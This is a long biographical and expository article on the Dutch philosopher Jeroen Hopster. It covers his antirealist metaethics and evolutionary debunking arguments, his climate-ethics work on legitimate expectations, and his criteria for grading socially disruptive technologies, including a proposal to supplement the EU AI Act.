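# Jeroen Hopster: from metaethics to the ethics of socially disruptive technologies

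## Career, posts and collaborators

Jeroen Hopster (born 1987) is a Dutch philosopher and an assistant professor at the Ethics Institute of Utrecht University. He started in metaethics, the study of what moral claims are about and whether they can be objectively true. In his doctoral thesis, he argued against moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true independently of anyone's attitudes. Since 2021 most of his publications have dealt with socially disruptive technologies (SDTs), which upset social practices, institutions, norms or concepts so deeply that people must reorient themselves. His examples include artificial intelligence, birth control and cultured meat. He has also published a smaller body of work on the ethics of climate policy, and he writes regularly in Dutch for general readers.

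### Posts

Hopster completed his doctorate at Utrecht in February 2019 under the philosopher Herman Philipse. In his thesis, *Moral Objectivity* (Hopster, 2019), he argues over six articles that findings from biology, psychology and history count against moral realism but leave room for a more modest, antirealist kind of objectivity. The thesis was part of "Evolutionary Ethics", a Dutch Research Council (NWO) project on what evolutionary explanations of morality imply for ethics and metaethics. Michael Klenk, later a frequent co-author, had finished a doctorate in the same project seven months earlier. Philipse also supervised Klenk's thesis (Klenk, 2018), with H. C. Sauer as co-supervisor, while the Utrecht repository lists only Philipse for Hopster's.

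During his doctorate, Hopster held a visiting fellowship at Harvard University. After the doctorate, he worked on climate uncertainty, risk and precaution at the University of Graz in Austria, funded by a Rubicon grant, which NWO gives to recent PhDs for research abroad. He mentions both stays, without years, in *Jeroen Hopster*, his profile at 4TU.Ethics, the joint ethics centre of the Dutch technical universities.

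He also had a postdoctoral post at Utrecht, on a project titled "Ethics of Evolution and Technology". The evidence is an undated author's note on a bookseller's page, Bookswagon's *Jeroen Hopster*, so it deserves some caution. According to the note, he planned to use evolutionary theory to explain technomoral change, in which technology contributes to changes in moral norms, values, beliefs or practices. He would then evaluate that change using a constructivist ethics, roughly one on which people build moral standards rather than discover them. If the note is accurate, his interest in technology grew directly out of his evolutionary work.

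In 2021 Hopster was at the University of Twente, his affiliation on *What are socially disruptive technologies?* (2021), which the journal *Technology in Society* received in April and accepted in September of that year. By September 2023 he had returned to Utrecht, where he was an assistant professor. He still held that rank in August 2026, according to Utrecht University's page *Dr. Jeroen Hopster*, which lists technology dynamics, climate change, animal ethics and Tibetan Buddhism in the West among his areas of expertise.

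### The ESDiT programme

Most of the work on technology is part of Ethics of Socially Disruptive Technologies (ESDiT), a Dutch research programme in which Hopster is a senior researcher. NWO awarded the programme 17.9 million euros in 2019, according to Leiden University's *Gravitation Grant for innovative outlook on the social and ethical challenges* (2019). The money came from Gravitation, a scheme that supports consortia of leading researchers for ten years. Six projects shared 113.5 million euros in that round, and ESDiT was the first philosophy project to win a Gravitation grant, as the University of Twente noted in its announcement of the same title.

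Philip Brey, a philosopher of technology at Twente, was the main applicant. The five co-applicants were Ibo van de Poel and Sabine Roeser of Delft, Ingrid Robeyns of Utrecht, Peter-Paul Verbeek of Twente and Wijnand IJsselsteijn of Eindhoven. Wageningen, Leiden and the university hospital in Utrecht also take part, which makes seven institutions. Work began in January 2020, according to a job advertisement on University Positions. With the universities' own contributions the budget comes to 27 million euros, a figure that also appears in an interview with Brey, the Social Trends Institute's *What Do Disruptive Technologies Disrupt?*

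The applicants said they aimed to revise old philosophical concepts, such as autonomy, justice and responsibility, that new technology puts under strain. Brey described a broader scope in the interview, saying the programme would study disruption to the basic functioning of society, to individual life and behaviour, to the natural environment, and to basic concepts and beliefs. By then, its members had listed about sixty technologies they considered socially disruptive, including genome editing, blockchain, smart grids and carbon dioxide removal.

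Hopster took up the question of what the items on this long and mixed list have in common. He took the label "socially disruptive technologies" (SDTs) from the research plan of Brey and colleagues and, in the 2021 paper, tried to define it and give criteria for it. In the acknowledgements he thanks Julia Hermann, a philosopher at Twente, for working out the criteria with him. The practical side of the programme has moved more slowly. In April 2026, six years into a ten-year grant, Twente was advertising for a postdoctoral researcher to develop methods of assessing SDTs, because existing ethical approaches "are poorly equipped" for the task, according to 4TU.Ethics' *Postdoctoral Researcher in Ethical Assessment of Technology-Driven Social Disruption*.

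ESDiT's members set out their common ground in *Ethics of Socially Disruptive Technologies*, an open-access textbook published by Open Book Publishers on 5 September 2023. Its eight editors are van de Poel, Lily Frank, Hermann, Hopster, Dominic Lenzi, Sven Nyholm, Behnam Taebi and Elena Ziliotti. The book (van de Poel, Frank and colleagues, 2023) covers four cases: social media, social robots, climate engineering and artificial wombs. These technologies challenge concepts as well as practices. Artificial wombs, for instance, may affect what people mean by motherhood and birth, and climate engineering bears on what the living owe to later generations.

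The book has 186 pages and six chapters, all written by groups of authors. Van de Poel led the opening chapter, with Hopster among five contributors. *Introduction* distinguishes technologies that merely have large effects from those that challenge existing institutions and social practices. Hopster was the first author of the last chapter, *Conceptual Disruption and the Ethics of Technology* (2023), which he wrote with Brey and other colleagues. The group came from Utrecht, Twente, Delft and the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam. Conceptual disruption occurs when a concept no longer serves its purpose, for example because a new technology creates cases it cannot classify. The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson singled out the treatment of this notion for praise in an endorsement for the publisher.

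### Collaborators

Hopster wrote all but one of his metaethical papers alone. He wrote *Why Metaethics Needs Empirical Moral Psychology* (2020) with Klenk, the only co-author he has worked with on both metaethics and technology. That same year, he and Klenk edited a volume on philosophical progress and method with Hermann and Wouter Kalf. In 2022 Hopster published *Pistols, Pills, Pork and Ploughs*, on how technologies contribute to moral revolutions, with eight co-authors, including Klenk and Hermann. Klenk also led a survey of the literature on such revolutions, with Hopster as one of seven authors.

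Utrecht University's publication list includes two papers from these years that Hopster wrote with a single co-author. He wrote one in 2022 with John Danaher, who works on the ethics and law of technology, about why future moral revolutions should matter to people now. He wrote the other in 2023 with Guido Löhr about conceptual engineering, the practice of assessing concepts and revising, replacing or deliberately keeping them. Löhr also wrote a paper with Hopster and four others about who gets to define "nature" in debates over climate technology and biotechnology, and helped edit a 2024 journal issue on SDTs and conceptual engineering.

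Danaher has both criticised Hopster's work and collaborated with him. In January 2025, Hopster, Jon Rueda and R. Hillenbrink published a reply to an account of technomoral change by Danaher and Henrik Skaug Sætra. Three months later, a paper on the governance of heritable genome editing appeared in its journal issue, with Rueda as first author and Hopster and Danaher among the co-authors. Rueda had come across the programme early on, when he was a doctoral fellow in Granada and one of the two people who interviewed Brey about it.

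Two of Hopster's collaborations concern AI governance. He and Matthijs Maas, a researcher in AI law and policy, wrote *The Technology Triad* (2023), on disruptive AI, gaps in regulation and changing values. A 2025 proposal by Samuela Marchiori of Delft (first author), Hopster, Björn Lundgren and others would complement the European Union's AI Act, which sorts AI systems by risk, with an approach that considers how socially disruptive they are. Anderson, Hopster and Lundgren's *Defining socially disruptive technologies and reframing the ethical challenges they pose* (September 2026), the newest major paper in Utrecht University's list, proposes a new definition of SDTs, five years after Hopster published his own.

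### Climate ethics

At Graz, Hopster worked on the precautionary principle, roughly the rule that a serious threat can justify protective measures before its likelihood is known. Almost any action, including the precaution itself, could conceivably lead to catastrophe, so the principle would forbid everything if conceivability were enough. In an abstract on PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers, Hopster grants that any plausible version must therefore state an epistemic threshold, the minimum evidence needed to justify precaution. A harm that clears the threshold is a "real possibility". Critics doubt that anyone can set this threshold well. In climate science, the probability of a harm and scientists' confidence in that probability often diverge, and it is not obvious how to combine them. Hopster thinks the problem can be solved, and defends the principle as a rule for decisions in which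 cost-benefit analysis yields no answer.

His current climate project, "Lost in Transition", is about people who lose out because of climate measures. NWO funds it with a Veni, a personal grant for researchers who have recently completed a doctorate, and Utrecht University lists it as running from 2024 to 2028. In *Philosopher Jeroen Hopster*, an interview for Utrecht University, he gives the example of a farmer who expected ten years ago to be able to expand the business. Government policy encouraged this expectation and the farmer invested, but the government then revised the policy. The example raises the question of whether the farmer has a moral right to compensation.

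The working hypothesis in Utrecht University's *Just Transitions*, the project's site, is that a frustrated expectation can carry enough moral weight to justify relief, but can lose that weight if evidence no longer supports it or if it rests on moral norms that no longer hold. Hopster (2025) develops this idea in *The Weight of Legitimate Expectations in a Just Climate Transition*. He argues that people use the phrase "legitimate expectations" for three kinds of claim, each with its own structure of justification. He also argues that an expectation's justification may weaken over time, so the duties it creates are pro tanto, meaning that they count but changed circumstances can override them.

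This would seem to favour compensating the farmer for money spent while the government was still encouraging expansion, and to count against compensation for money spent once the change of course was clear. Much then depends on when a reasonable farmer should have seen the change coming, which is a question about evidence as much as fairness. The project is also related to Hopster's work on technology. If a new technology helps to change the norms behind an expectation, the expectation may lose force. He connected the two subjects in a short commentary of January 2026 on human "disenhancement", SDTs and legitimate expectations.

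### Books, magazines and a meeting on concepts

Hopster began writing for newspapers and magazines years before he finished his doctorate, and he still does. He is an editor of the Dutch philosophy periodical *Wijsgerig Perspectief*, where he put together an issue on disruptive technology in 2023, and he discusses a moral dilemma every month in *Filosofie Magazine*. The Ethics Institute has appointed him a public engagement fellow, and since 2024 he has been a member of the Utrecht Young Academy, a body for early-career researchers at the university.

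His books for general readers have little to do with technology. *Bouddha philosophe* (2016), written with H. de Wit, was published in France. *Food for Thought* (2018) is about world philosophy, and he also has a book on informal fallacies. *De andere afslag* ("The Other Turning", 2018) defends "what if" questions about history, which Hopster wanted to make respectable again, according to the review *Wat als?* He wrote a series of essays on chance in 2016 and returned to the subject in *Toeval* ("Chance", 2024), where he examines, among other things, its role in the courts and in democracy. According to Maastricht University's lecture notice *Chance and Coincidence*, he holds that people have more control over chance than they tend to think, because they can regulate how much of it to allow in social life and can take the opportunities it offers. *Toeval* was one of five titles shortlisted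 for the 2025 Socratesbeker, a Dutch prize for philosophy books, as its publisher, Boom, reported in *Shortlist Socratesbeker 2025 bekend* (2025).

The Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences has given Hopster an Early Career Partnership. The academy awards at most ten of these a year, each worth up to 10,000 euros, to fund an interdisciplinary meeting, according to Tilburg University's *KNAW Early Career Partnership*. Hopster planned a meeting on conceptual change for January 2026. Psychologists, historians, linguists and researchers of cultural evolution study how concepts change, mostly within their own fields, and he wanted to bring them together with philosophers who ask what "creativity", "expertise" or "intelligence" should mean now that AI exists. There appears to be no published account of the meeting or of any results.

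## Doctoral work on moral realism and evolution, 2017 to 2020

Hopster spent much of his doctorate on evolutionary debunking arguments. According to these arguments, natural selection helped produce our moral beliefs, so those beliefs probably do not track the independent truths that moral realists believe in.

### Street's Darwinian Dilemma

The best-known version is the "Darwinian Dilemma", which the American philosopher Sharon Street published in 2006. It runs roughly as follows.

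1. Natural selection strongly shaped our basic evaluative tendencies: the unreflective inclinations, many of them shared with other animals, to treat some behaviour as called for.
2. These tendencies shaped our considered moral judgements. Had the tendencies been very different, the judgements would have differed too, in loosely corresponding ways.
3. A realist must therefore say whether selection's influence on our judgements had anything to do with the independent moral truths.
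4. If it had nothing to do with them, a match between our judgements and the truths would be a remarkable coincidence, and we have no reason to think our judgements reliable.
5. If it did, then grasping moral truths must have helped our ancestors to reproduce. This is a scientific hypothesis, and Street thinks it a poor one. A better explanation is that certain judgements spread because they prompted behaviour that left more descendants, whether or not they were true.

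Realists thus have to choose between scepticism about moral knowledge and bad biology.

Evolution can easily explain why we believe that parents have a duty to care for their children, and even a realist can accept the explanation. Michael Huemer (2016) uses this example in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*. Ancestors who accepted a strong obligation to their own children tended to leave more surviving offspring than those who denied it. If selection had no connection with moral truth, then for all we could tell, parents might owe their children nothing, or infanticide might even be laudable. Selection would have given us the same belief in any case, so we would be lucky if it were true.

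Suppose instead that our ancestors believed they had a duty to feed their infants because they had detected that duty. Detecting it should then help explain the belief, but it is hard to see how. A mother who feeds her infant from an urge, and comes to think of feeding it as required, leaves as many descendants as one who has also grasped an independent truth.

Parents may still have such a duty. Street accepts the duty but rejects realism, because she thinks moral truths depend on what people value, and evolution helps to explain why people value their children. Her argument is one form of a wider puzzle. Many philosophers assume both that our normative judgements are mostly true and that causal forces produced them, so they need to explain why the judgements those forces led us to make are largely the true ones. Hopster devoted a separate article to this puzzle, *Striking Coincidences*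 (2019), whose abstract appears on PhilPeople.

### Which evolutionary details matter

In 2018 Hopster argued that the biological details matter to evolutionary debunking arguments, though many philosophers in this debate treat them as interchangeable. *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science* quotes Guy Kahane, who thinks it enough that some evolutionary explanation is likely to be true, and Katia Vavova, who finds the particular explanation philosophically uninteresting. Hopster's reason was that different debunkers need different details. Street needs evolution to have had a large influence on our judgements, but her argument doesn't depend on whether evolution could have gone another way. One argument by the philosopher of biology Michael Ruse does depend on this, because it requires that we might easily have evolved to hold very different moral beliefs. Termites must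 eat one another's faeces to recover parasites they lose when they moult. Ruse imagines humans descended from termites, who would presumably have made this a high ethical imperative.

Hopster thinks Street's and Ruse's arguments can help each other. A common reply to Street is that a third factor links selection to moral truth. David Enoch, for instance, assumes that survival is at least somewhat good. Selection favours what promotes survival, so it tends to push us towards judgements that are somewhat right, including the judgement that we should care for our children. Hopster uses Ruse's point about contingency to defend Street against this reply. He objects that cheating, stealing and free-riding can promote survival too. An assumption as general as Enoch's would allow many sets of moral beliefs to evolve, including ones that realists consider false, so it cannot assure us that our own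 set is the right one.

A realist may reply to Ruse that evolution had less freedom than he imagines. The biologist Jeffrey Schloss argues that only animals much like us could develop a moral sense, because it requires intelligence, sociality, long infant dependence and even upright walking. If so, moral termites are impossible. But a realist who accepts this concedes that biology tightly constrains what moral creatures believe, and Street's argument depends on evolution having such a large influence.

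The combination is clever, but it leaves realists a reply. They could accept Street's premise, explain the match between beliefs and truths through the value of survival, and use Schloss's constraints to deny that very different moralities could have evolved. Hopster's better evidence against this position is that cheating and self-serving norms did evolve in our own species. A realist who appeals to survival has to explain why selection misled us about these but not about our children.

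According to its abstract, *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science* gives empirical and theoretical reasons to doubt the evolutionary hypotheses of Street and Richard Joyce, another leading debunker. This supports Hopster's view that the details matter, but also weakens the argument he was trying to strengthen.

### Why evolution is not enough

Hopster thought the realist's most promising move was to deny that evolution had much influence on our considered judgements. Many people now believe that all human beings deserve respect regardless of group, or that animals have moral claims on us. These beliefs became widespread only recently, and it is not obvious that they help anyone to reproduce. Street accepts that considered judgements can differ greatly from evolved inclinations, but the more they differ, the less her biological premise explains them.

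A realist can then sort moral beliefs case by case. Concern for future generations may owe little to evolution, while racial prejudice may owe a lot to it, and realists are happy to see that prejudice debunked. The belief that we have a duty to our children is harder to sort, because it may be both a product of selection and true. Huemer, however, lists the idea that one's own offspring matter more than other people among the apparent biases of evolution. In a 2019 article on speciesism, roughly prejudice in favour of one's own species, Hopster took such selective debunking outside metaethics and proposed applying it to positions on either side that rely heavily on intuition.

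A debunker who relies only on evolution can therefore explain the beliefs that realists find easiest to give up, but few of those they most want to keep. This is why Hopster extends Street's argument from biology to history. When realists say that people came to believe in equality by grasping a moral truth, they are explaining a historical event, and historians may have a better explanation. In 2018 he only sketched one, leaving the detailed history to later work. He proposed that people extended an evolved capacity for empathy beyond kin and neighbours, with the help of social learning, factual knowledge and a norm of impartiality. The process took a very long time and people still dispute where moral concern should end, which he thinks would be odd if they had been perceiving a truth.

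### Why have moral values converged?

Hopster took up part of this task in a 2020 article answering Huemer, who had used the history of morality to argue for realism. Huemer is an intuitionist who thinks we can know some moral truths by intellectual intuition, much as we know truths of mathematics. He argues that societies have been moving towards liberalism for centuries, and faster in the last two. He uses "liberalism" to mean a broad outlook that recognises the moral equality of persons, respects individual dignity and opposes gratuitous violence and coercion. Europe's murder rate fell from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3 today. Every country has outlawed slavery. No country was a democracy by modern standards in 1800, and about half are now, by Huemer's count.

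Hopster agrees with Huemer that biology cannot account for this. American segregation laws lasted until the 1960s, and genetic change in that decade does not explain their end. Huemer also doubts that separate cultural causes could have moved attitudes to war, torture, slavery and women's suffrage in the same direction at about the same time. He thinks that liberalism is correct and that people are slowly overcoming the biases that kept them from recognising this. In each generation, a few people overcome slightly more of these biases than their contemporaries. John Locke, for example, argued for religious toleration but would not extend it to atheists. Once a society has accepted one reform, the next becomes easier to imagine.

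Hopster accepts that there is a trend, although he thinks it is less robust than Huemer suggests and notes that identifying it involves some selection and a Western perspective. *Testing Moral Progress*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, is more sceptical and argues that the record shows change but no clear narrowing of opinion. Hopster's main reply is that the coincidence is much smaller than it looks, because the changes were not independent. Opponents of slavery and of racism often fought the same practice. American campaigners for racial and for sexual equality borrowed each other's appeals to rights. Countries copied, pressured and negotiated with one another, and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 came out of such a negotiation, after a war in which many countries had seen the same horrors.

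Societies also came to resemble each other in wealth, technology, health and schooling, and similar conditions tend to produce similar problems. If moral norms help people cooperate, we should expect industrial, trading societies to settle on similar norms. The evidence here is weaker, because although violence has fallen as wealth and education have risen, Hopster admits that the causes are hard to separate. The blog post takes a different approach and reaches a compatible result, which is that rising wealth fits the variation in values much better than the idea that people gradually learn moral truths.

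Hopster's best example is slavery. People had disputed its morality long before abolitionism gained support, so a new moral insight cannot by itself explain the timing of abolition. Drawing on work by Nigel Pleasants, Hopster argues that abolition succeeded once the market economy and wage labour offered a competitive alternative to forced labour. Before that, even people who saw that slavery was wrong found it hard to imagine doing without slaves.

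Reasoning still has a role in this history. People dislike being caught in an inconsistency, and a dog owner who condemns dog fighting may have trouble defending factory farming. Campaigners against discrimination have often used arguments of this form. Hopster adds that moral change tends to follow when previously excluded groups join the discussion, as it did with slavery, racism and sexism. He finds that the change was mostly led by interest groups demanding what they were owed, whereas he would expect small circles of experts to have led it if moral discovery resembled discovery in mathematics.

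Realists can answer much of this, partly with Hopster's own evidence. On Huemer's account, people miss moral truths because of bias, and a society that lives off slave labour has a strong motive not to see what is wrong with it. Wage labour weakened that motive and let more people see the wrong, so a realist should expect abolition to succeed roughly when it did. (Huemer himself did not argue this way, and dismissed the economic explanation as speculative.) The demand for consistency also leaves a gap, because it requires us to treat like cases alike but does not establish that a foreigner and a neighbour are alike in the relevant respect. Hopster concedes that this is a moral premise, and that people can restore consistency by becoming less inclusive. He thinks historical experience explains why they so often became more inclusive instead, while the realist will reply that they did so because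 it was right.

Hopster responds that the last step adds nothing a historian could use. He argues that if wealth, imitation, war and argument already explain the change, an appeal to independent moral truth is redundant, and also obscure, since nobody has explained how intuition reaches such truths. Huemer replies that mathematical facts seem to cause nothing either, yet we know some of them. When he says that slavery ended because it was unjust, he means that its injustice, together with a general tendency for moral beliefs to improve, made abolition probable, which does not require injustice to have causal powers. This bears on Hopster's historical argument of 2018, which targeted realists who give moral truths causal powers. Hopster counted Huemer among them, but by 2020 he noted that Huemer leaves open whether moral truths have such powers.

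Much of the disagreement therefore depends on whether intuition can give us knowledge of this kind at all. Huemer assumes that it can, and social history cannot settle the question. Hopster does show that convergence is poor evidence for realism, because antirealists can explain it at least as well. His case against realism is more modest, and he says himself that the historical comparison only makes antirealism more plausible, other things being equal.

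### Objectivity as standpoint-invariance

In *Two Accounts of Moral Objectivity*, Hopster (2017) tries to keep much of the idea that torturing people for fun is wrong whatever the torturer thinks, which giving up realism would seem to rule out. For realists, an objective moral truth is attitude-independent, like the fact that the Earth goes round the sun. Hopster instead proposes standpoint-invariance, on which a moral judgement is objective to the extent that it holds up from many different evaluative standpoints.

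He builds this on Street's "Humean constructivism". In this view, a person's evaluative standpoint is the full set of their normative judgements. A judgement about what they have reason to do is correct if it survives scrutiny from that standpoint, given the non-moral facts. Someone who orders bluefin tuna without knowing that the species is endangered may be mistaken by her own standards, if she cares about endangered species and about being well informed. She can also be mistaken through inconsistency or lack of imagination. Other people can therefore criticise her choice, and may see what follows from her values before she does.

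A judgement is then more objective the more varied the standpoints from which it holds. On this view, the duty to care for one's children would presumably be very objective. Humans share most of their evolutionary history and so have many needs and preferences in common, which means that the duty would hold from almost any human standpoint. Its evolutionary origin, which was a problem for the realist, now helps to explain why it is objective.

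The hard case is someone whose standpoint really supports cruelty, such as the Caligula imagined by the philosopher Allan Gibbard, who wants to torture people for fun and is fully coherent and well informed. Hopster has to say that this Caligula makes no mistake about his own reasons, although everyone else may have reason to stop him. He softens this by noting that the historical Caligula was probably far from coherent, and that a perfectly coherent one would be so alien that our intuitions about him may be unreliable. He also suggests that in the most extreme cases such a creature should not count as a moral agent. This last suggestion is risky, because if we may exclude people from the test for coherently disagreeing, almost any judgement could pass as fully invariant.

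A different problem arises with a former Ku Klux Klan member who now thinks he was wrong to be a racist. Hopster can agree with him if his old values already contained some reason to reject racism that he had overlooked. If they did not, Hopster thinks the self-criticism is confused or the example incoherent. I find no confusion in it. People do condemn their former values outright, not only their failure to notice what those values implied, and realists explain this more easily.

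### What people mean by "objective"

Hopster's defence is that ordinary people are less realist than philosophers suppose. He relies on surveys that ask whether, when two people disagree about a moral statement, one of them must be wrong. In a 2013 study by Jennifer Wright and colleagues, most participants classed first-trimester abortion as a moral issue, but they treated it as objective in only 15% of cases. For robbing a bank to pay for a holiday, the figure was between 60% and 85%. Hopster also says that people tend to be "cultural absolutists, but galactic relativists". In another study, people tended to say that one party must be wrong when both came from their own culture, but became more relativist as the cultures grew more distant, with aliens as the most distant case.

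These results suit a graded notion of objectivity, as does an experiment in which Geoffrey Goodwin and John Darley gave students false figures about how many of their peers agreed with them on moral statements. Students who saw low figures were less likely to call the statements objective. But agreement among students is very different from invariance under full reflection, and someone who is a realist about bank robbery and a relativist about abortion could give the same survey answers. Hopster grants that realists may accommodate the findings equally well.

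Two years later he was more cautious about what such surveys can show. Hopster (2019), in *The meta-ethical significance of experiments about folk moral objectivism*, accepts that people are "meta-ethical pluralists", who differ from one another and from one issue to the next in how objective they take morality to be. But he points out that the research does not directly address the traditional questions of metaethics, such as whether there are independent moral truths, since it studies whether people believe in them.

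In *Why Metaethics Needs Empirical Moral Psychology*, Hopster and Klenk (2020) found a more definite use for the surveys, which was to test a premise of another of Ruse's debunking arguments, separate from the one about termites. Ruse says that people experience morality as objective, that this experience is an adaptation that makes them better cooperators, and that they would have it whether or not objective moral truths existed. He concludes that such truths are redundant and that their apparent existence is an illusion. Philosophers had mostly attacked the step from redundancy to illusion. Hopster and Klenk instead reject the claim that people experience morality as objective, since people treat some moral issues as objective and others not. Ruse's argument therefore fails as a general argument about morality, although a narrower version might survive.

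They also ran a small pilot study to find out why the answers vary. They recruited participants through Amazon's crowdworking service, and 21 remained after attention checks. Participants read 35 statements, mostly on moral issues, and rated how important it was to them whether each one was true or false. They then said whether the statement was true, false or just an opinion, and whether someone who disagreed with them had to be wrong. A statement earned one point if the participant called it true or false and another if disagreement meant that somebody was wrong, for an objectivity score between 0 and 2. Importance was associated with objectivity, clearly for medium scores (t = 2.68, p = 0.014) and strongly for high ones (t = 7.42, p < 0.001).

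Hopster and Klenk call this preliminary support for the idea that people objectify what matters to them, but stress that the causation could run the other way. The sample is tiny. Some of the correlation may also come from the wording of the question, because a person who regards a statement as mere opinion has little reason to call its truth or falsity important. If the result holds up, it is a little awkward for standpoint-invariance, because how much an issue matters to me doesn't indicate how many other standpoints would support my view of it.

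Metaethicists often begin with an everyday concept and try to replace it with a more precise one, which Rudolf Carnap called explication. Critics object that a survey can reveal several uses of a word but cannot settle which one to adopt. Hopster and Klenk answer that philosophers analysing the everyday concept of morality must first describe it correctly, and that many had described it wrongly because they relied on armchair reflection.

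## Defining and grading socially disruptive technologies, 2021 to 2026

By 2021 people were applying the word "disruptive" to technologies as different as artificial intelligence, genome editing and 3D printing, but the best-known theory of disruption came from business studies. In *What are socially disruptive technologies?* (2021), Hopster attempted an explication of his own, looking for a more precise concept that would stay close to everyday usage and be more useful to researchers.

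### Disruption in markets

Clayton Christensen, who popularised the term "disruptive technology" in the 1990s, developed the business theory to explain how newcomers overtake successful firms. "Sustaining" technologies improve a product in ways that existing customers already value. A disruptive technology looks worse to those customers at first and appeals only to a fringe of the market, typically because it is cheaper, smaller or more convenient. While established firms keep serving their usual customers, the newcomer builds its own market and then challenges them. Hopster's example is the small floppy disk, which did not initially outperform its rivals but took a growing share of the market.

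This standard is so strict that Christensen denied that Uber had disrupted the taxi business, because its service was much like that of ordinary taxis. The theory also covers only markets, so it does not apply to how social media changed political communication and friendship, or how video calls changed working life. Hopster kept the word "disruption" because people already use it for these wider changes, and he thought that leaving it to business scholars would cause confusion.

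### Breadth and depth

Other scholars had already looked beyond markets. Hopster considered Beth-Anne Schuelke-Leech's account the most comprehensive. She distinguishes first-order disruptions, which stay within one market or industry, from second-order disruptions, which spread through society and change its institutions, policies and social relationships. *The Ethics of Disruptive Technologies* (Hopster 2022) gives single-serve coffee capsules as a first-order case. They disrupted the coffee market in the 1990s but had little effect elsewhere, apart from some on jobs and plastic waste. Hopster also counts Uber as a first-order disruption, a looser use of the term than Christensen would have allowed. His second-order example is blockchain, a technique for keeping shared digital records, which has begun to change finance, insurance and public administration.

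Schuelke-Leech's distinction concerns breadth, or how many areas of life a technology affects. Hopster thought it overlooked depth, or how far a technology unsettles basic concepts, values and ideas of what human beings are. The mechanical ventilator, for example, had a deep effect because it could keep a patient's heart and lungs working after the brain had permanently stopped, and doctors and families could not say whether such a patient was alive or dead.

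Hopster claims that second-order disruptions are always more ethically significant than first-order ones. The ventilator is a reason to doubt this. Its effects were mostly within medicine, but it raised the question of when a person has died, which is one of the hardest moral questions to come from any technology.

### What counts as social disruption

Hopster defines social disruption as the breakdown of a stable equilibrium or entrenched state of affairs in society, such as its norms, institutions, concepts, values or practices. If technology plays a major part, he calls this technosocial disruption, and the technologies involved are socially disruptive technologies (SDTs). He uses "disruption" for a change that has happened and "disruptiveness" for a technology's potential to cause one. The definition has to include potential because ethicists want to assess technologies such as the artificial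 womb before anyone uses them.

A technology can have enormous effects without being disruptive. Cities depend on wastewater treatment, but it keeps established ways of living going, so Hopster calls it a socially sustaining technology. Green energy is harder to classify because it lets people carry on with energy-intensive lives but also ends their reliance on non-renewable sources, which dates from the Industrial Revolution. Hopster argues that a technology can be socially disruptive as long as it upsets some important equilibrium, whatever else it sustains. Almost any successful technology upsets some established practice, so the category is very wide, and its limits depend on which practices count as important.

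Disruption also differs from transformation, which alters the basic structures of society and is hard to reverse, but may happen slowly. Disruption tends to be fast and unexpected, and for a time nobody knows what the new arrangement will be. Unlike a revolution, it can happen without anyone intending it.

### The seven criteria

Hopster then offers seven criteria for judging how disruptive a technology is. A technology does not have to meet all of them to count as an SDT, though Hopster says it must meet some. The more criteria it meets, and the more fully, the more disruptive it is.

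1. **Depth:** how far the technology affects deeply held beliefs, values, norms and basic human capacities. AI challenges the belief that only humans can reason or bear responsibility. The floppy disk challenged no basic concept.
2. **Range:** how many areas of life it affects. In 2021 Hopster expected exoskeletons, which can give soldiers more strength and endurance, to matter only to the military.
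3. **Valence:** how strongly people feel about its effects, for good or ill. Artificial wombs could change family structures and gender roles, which people care about more than they care about better batteries.
4. **Ethical salience:** how serious the moral issues are. Genome editing provokes heated debate about human enhancement, whereas coffee capsules raise only minor issues.
5. **Uncertainty:** how hard it is to foresee the effects, and to know how to classify or judge them.
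6. **Pace:** how quickly the change happens.
7. **Reversibility:** how hard the change is to undo. Reflecting sunlight away from the Earth to cool it could affect the planet for centuries.

Hopster treats depth as a core criterion and reversibility as a subsidiary one, but he does not specify the other weights or set a threshold for counting as a socially disruptive technology. Readers can therefore use the criteria to rank two technologies if one is more disruptive on all seven, but not to determine whether a deep but slow change is more disruptive than a shallow but sudden one.

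Some of the criteria also measure people's reactions, which can be a poor guide to a technology's effects. Hopster suggests treating the amount of ethical reflection a technology invites as a sign of how disruptive it is, so a technology could score highly because ethicists find it fashionable. Strength of feeling depends on whose feelings we consider. Hopster mentions that better batteries could relieve power shortages in the Global South, and people who live with those shortages may care a great deal about batteries.

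### Grading AI systems alongside the AI Act

Four years later, Hopster and seven colleagues proposed using a version of these criteria to supplement the European Union's AI Act. The Act defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and severity. It sorts AI systems into four categories, from minimal to unacceptable risk, and imposes stricter rules on the riskier ones. Its bans have applied since February 2025. Most duties for high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in late 2025 to postpone them.

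Marchiori, Hopster and colleagues (2025), in *A Social Disruptiveness-Based Approach to AI Governance*, support the Act but argue that a focus on risk can miss what they call soft impacts. Hard impacts, such as pollution or injury, are measurable and have a fairly clear cause. Soft impacts are changes in values, norms, concepts and practices. Smartphones, for example, changed how available people expect one another to be online, and generative AI is now challenging the idea of authorship.

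The Act recognises psychological and societal harms, but a regulator who uses its definition of risk still has to identify a harm and estimate its probability, and people disagree about whether the change to authorship is a harm. Marchiori and colleagues doubt that regulation is always feasible in such cases. They suggest public debate and new institutions outside the law, in keeping with Hopster's earlier work with Maas on AI, law and changing values.

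They grade AI systems on eight dimensions: depth, breadth, valence, ethical significance, uncertainty, pace of change, irreversibility and differential impact. The first seven are Hopster's 2021 criteria, slightly reworded. The eighth, differential impact, is new and is the extent to which a technology affects some groups differently from others. Hopster noted in 2021 that disruption can divide rich from poor or young from old, but did not make this a criterion. The overall grade runs from minimally to maximally disruptive, and a system can count as severely disruptive if it scores very high on one dimension or has milder effects on several.

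Marchiori and colleagues illustrate the method with three uses of AI: recruitment, assessment in higher education, and social scoring, in which an organisation rates people on their behaviour or personal characteristics.

| Use of AI | Status under the Act, according to Marchiori and colleagues | Illustrative ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Social scoring | Unacceptable risk, so banned | 7 high, 1 medium, 1 low |
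| Recruitment | High risk | 5 high, 1 medium, 2 low |
| Assessment in higher education | No compulsory rules | Moderate on several dimensions |

They call these scores speculative and say that a real assessment would need rigorous empirical methods. They also mistakenly count nine ratings for social scoring, although there are only eight dimensions. The mistake probably doesn't change the ranking, because social scoring still ranks above recruitment whichever rating we remove.

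The example from higher education is meant to show that a use of AI can deserve attention even where the Act sets no mandatory rules. It is a poor choice because Annex III of the Act already lists systems for evaluating learning outcomes among its high-risk uses.

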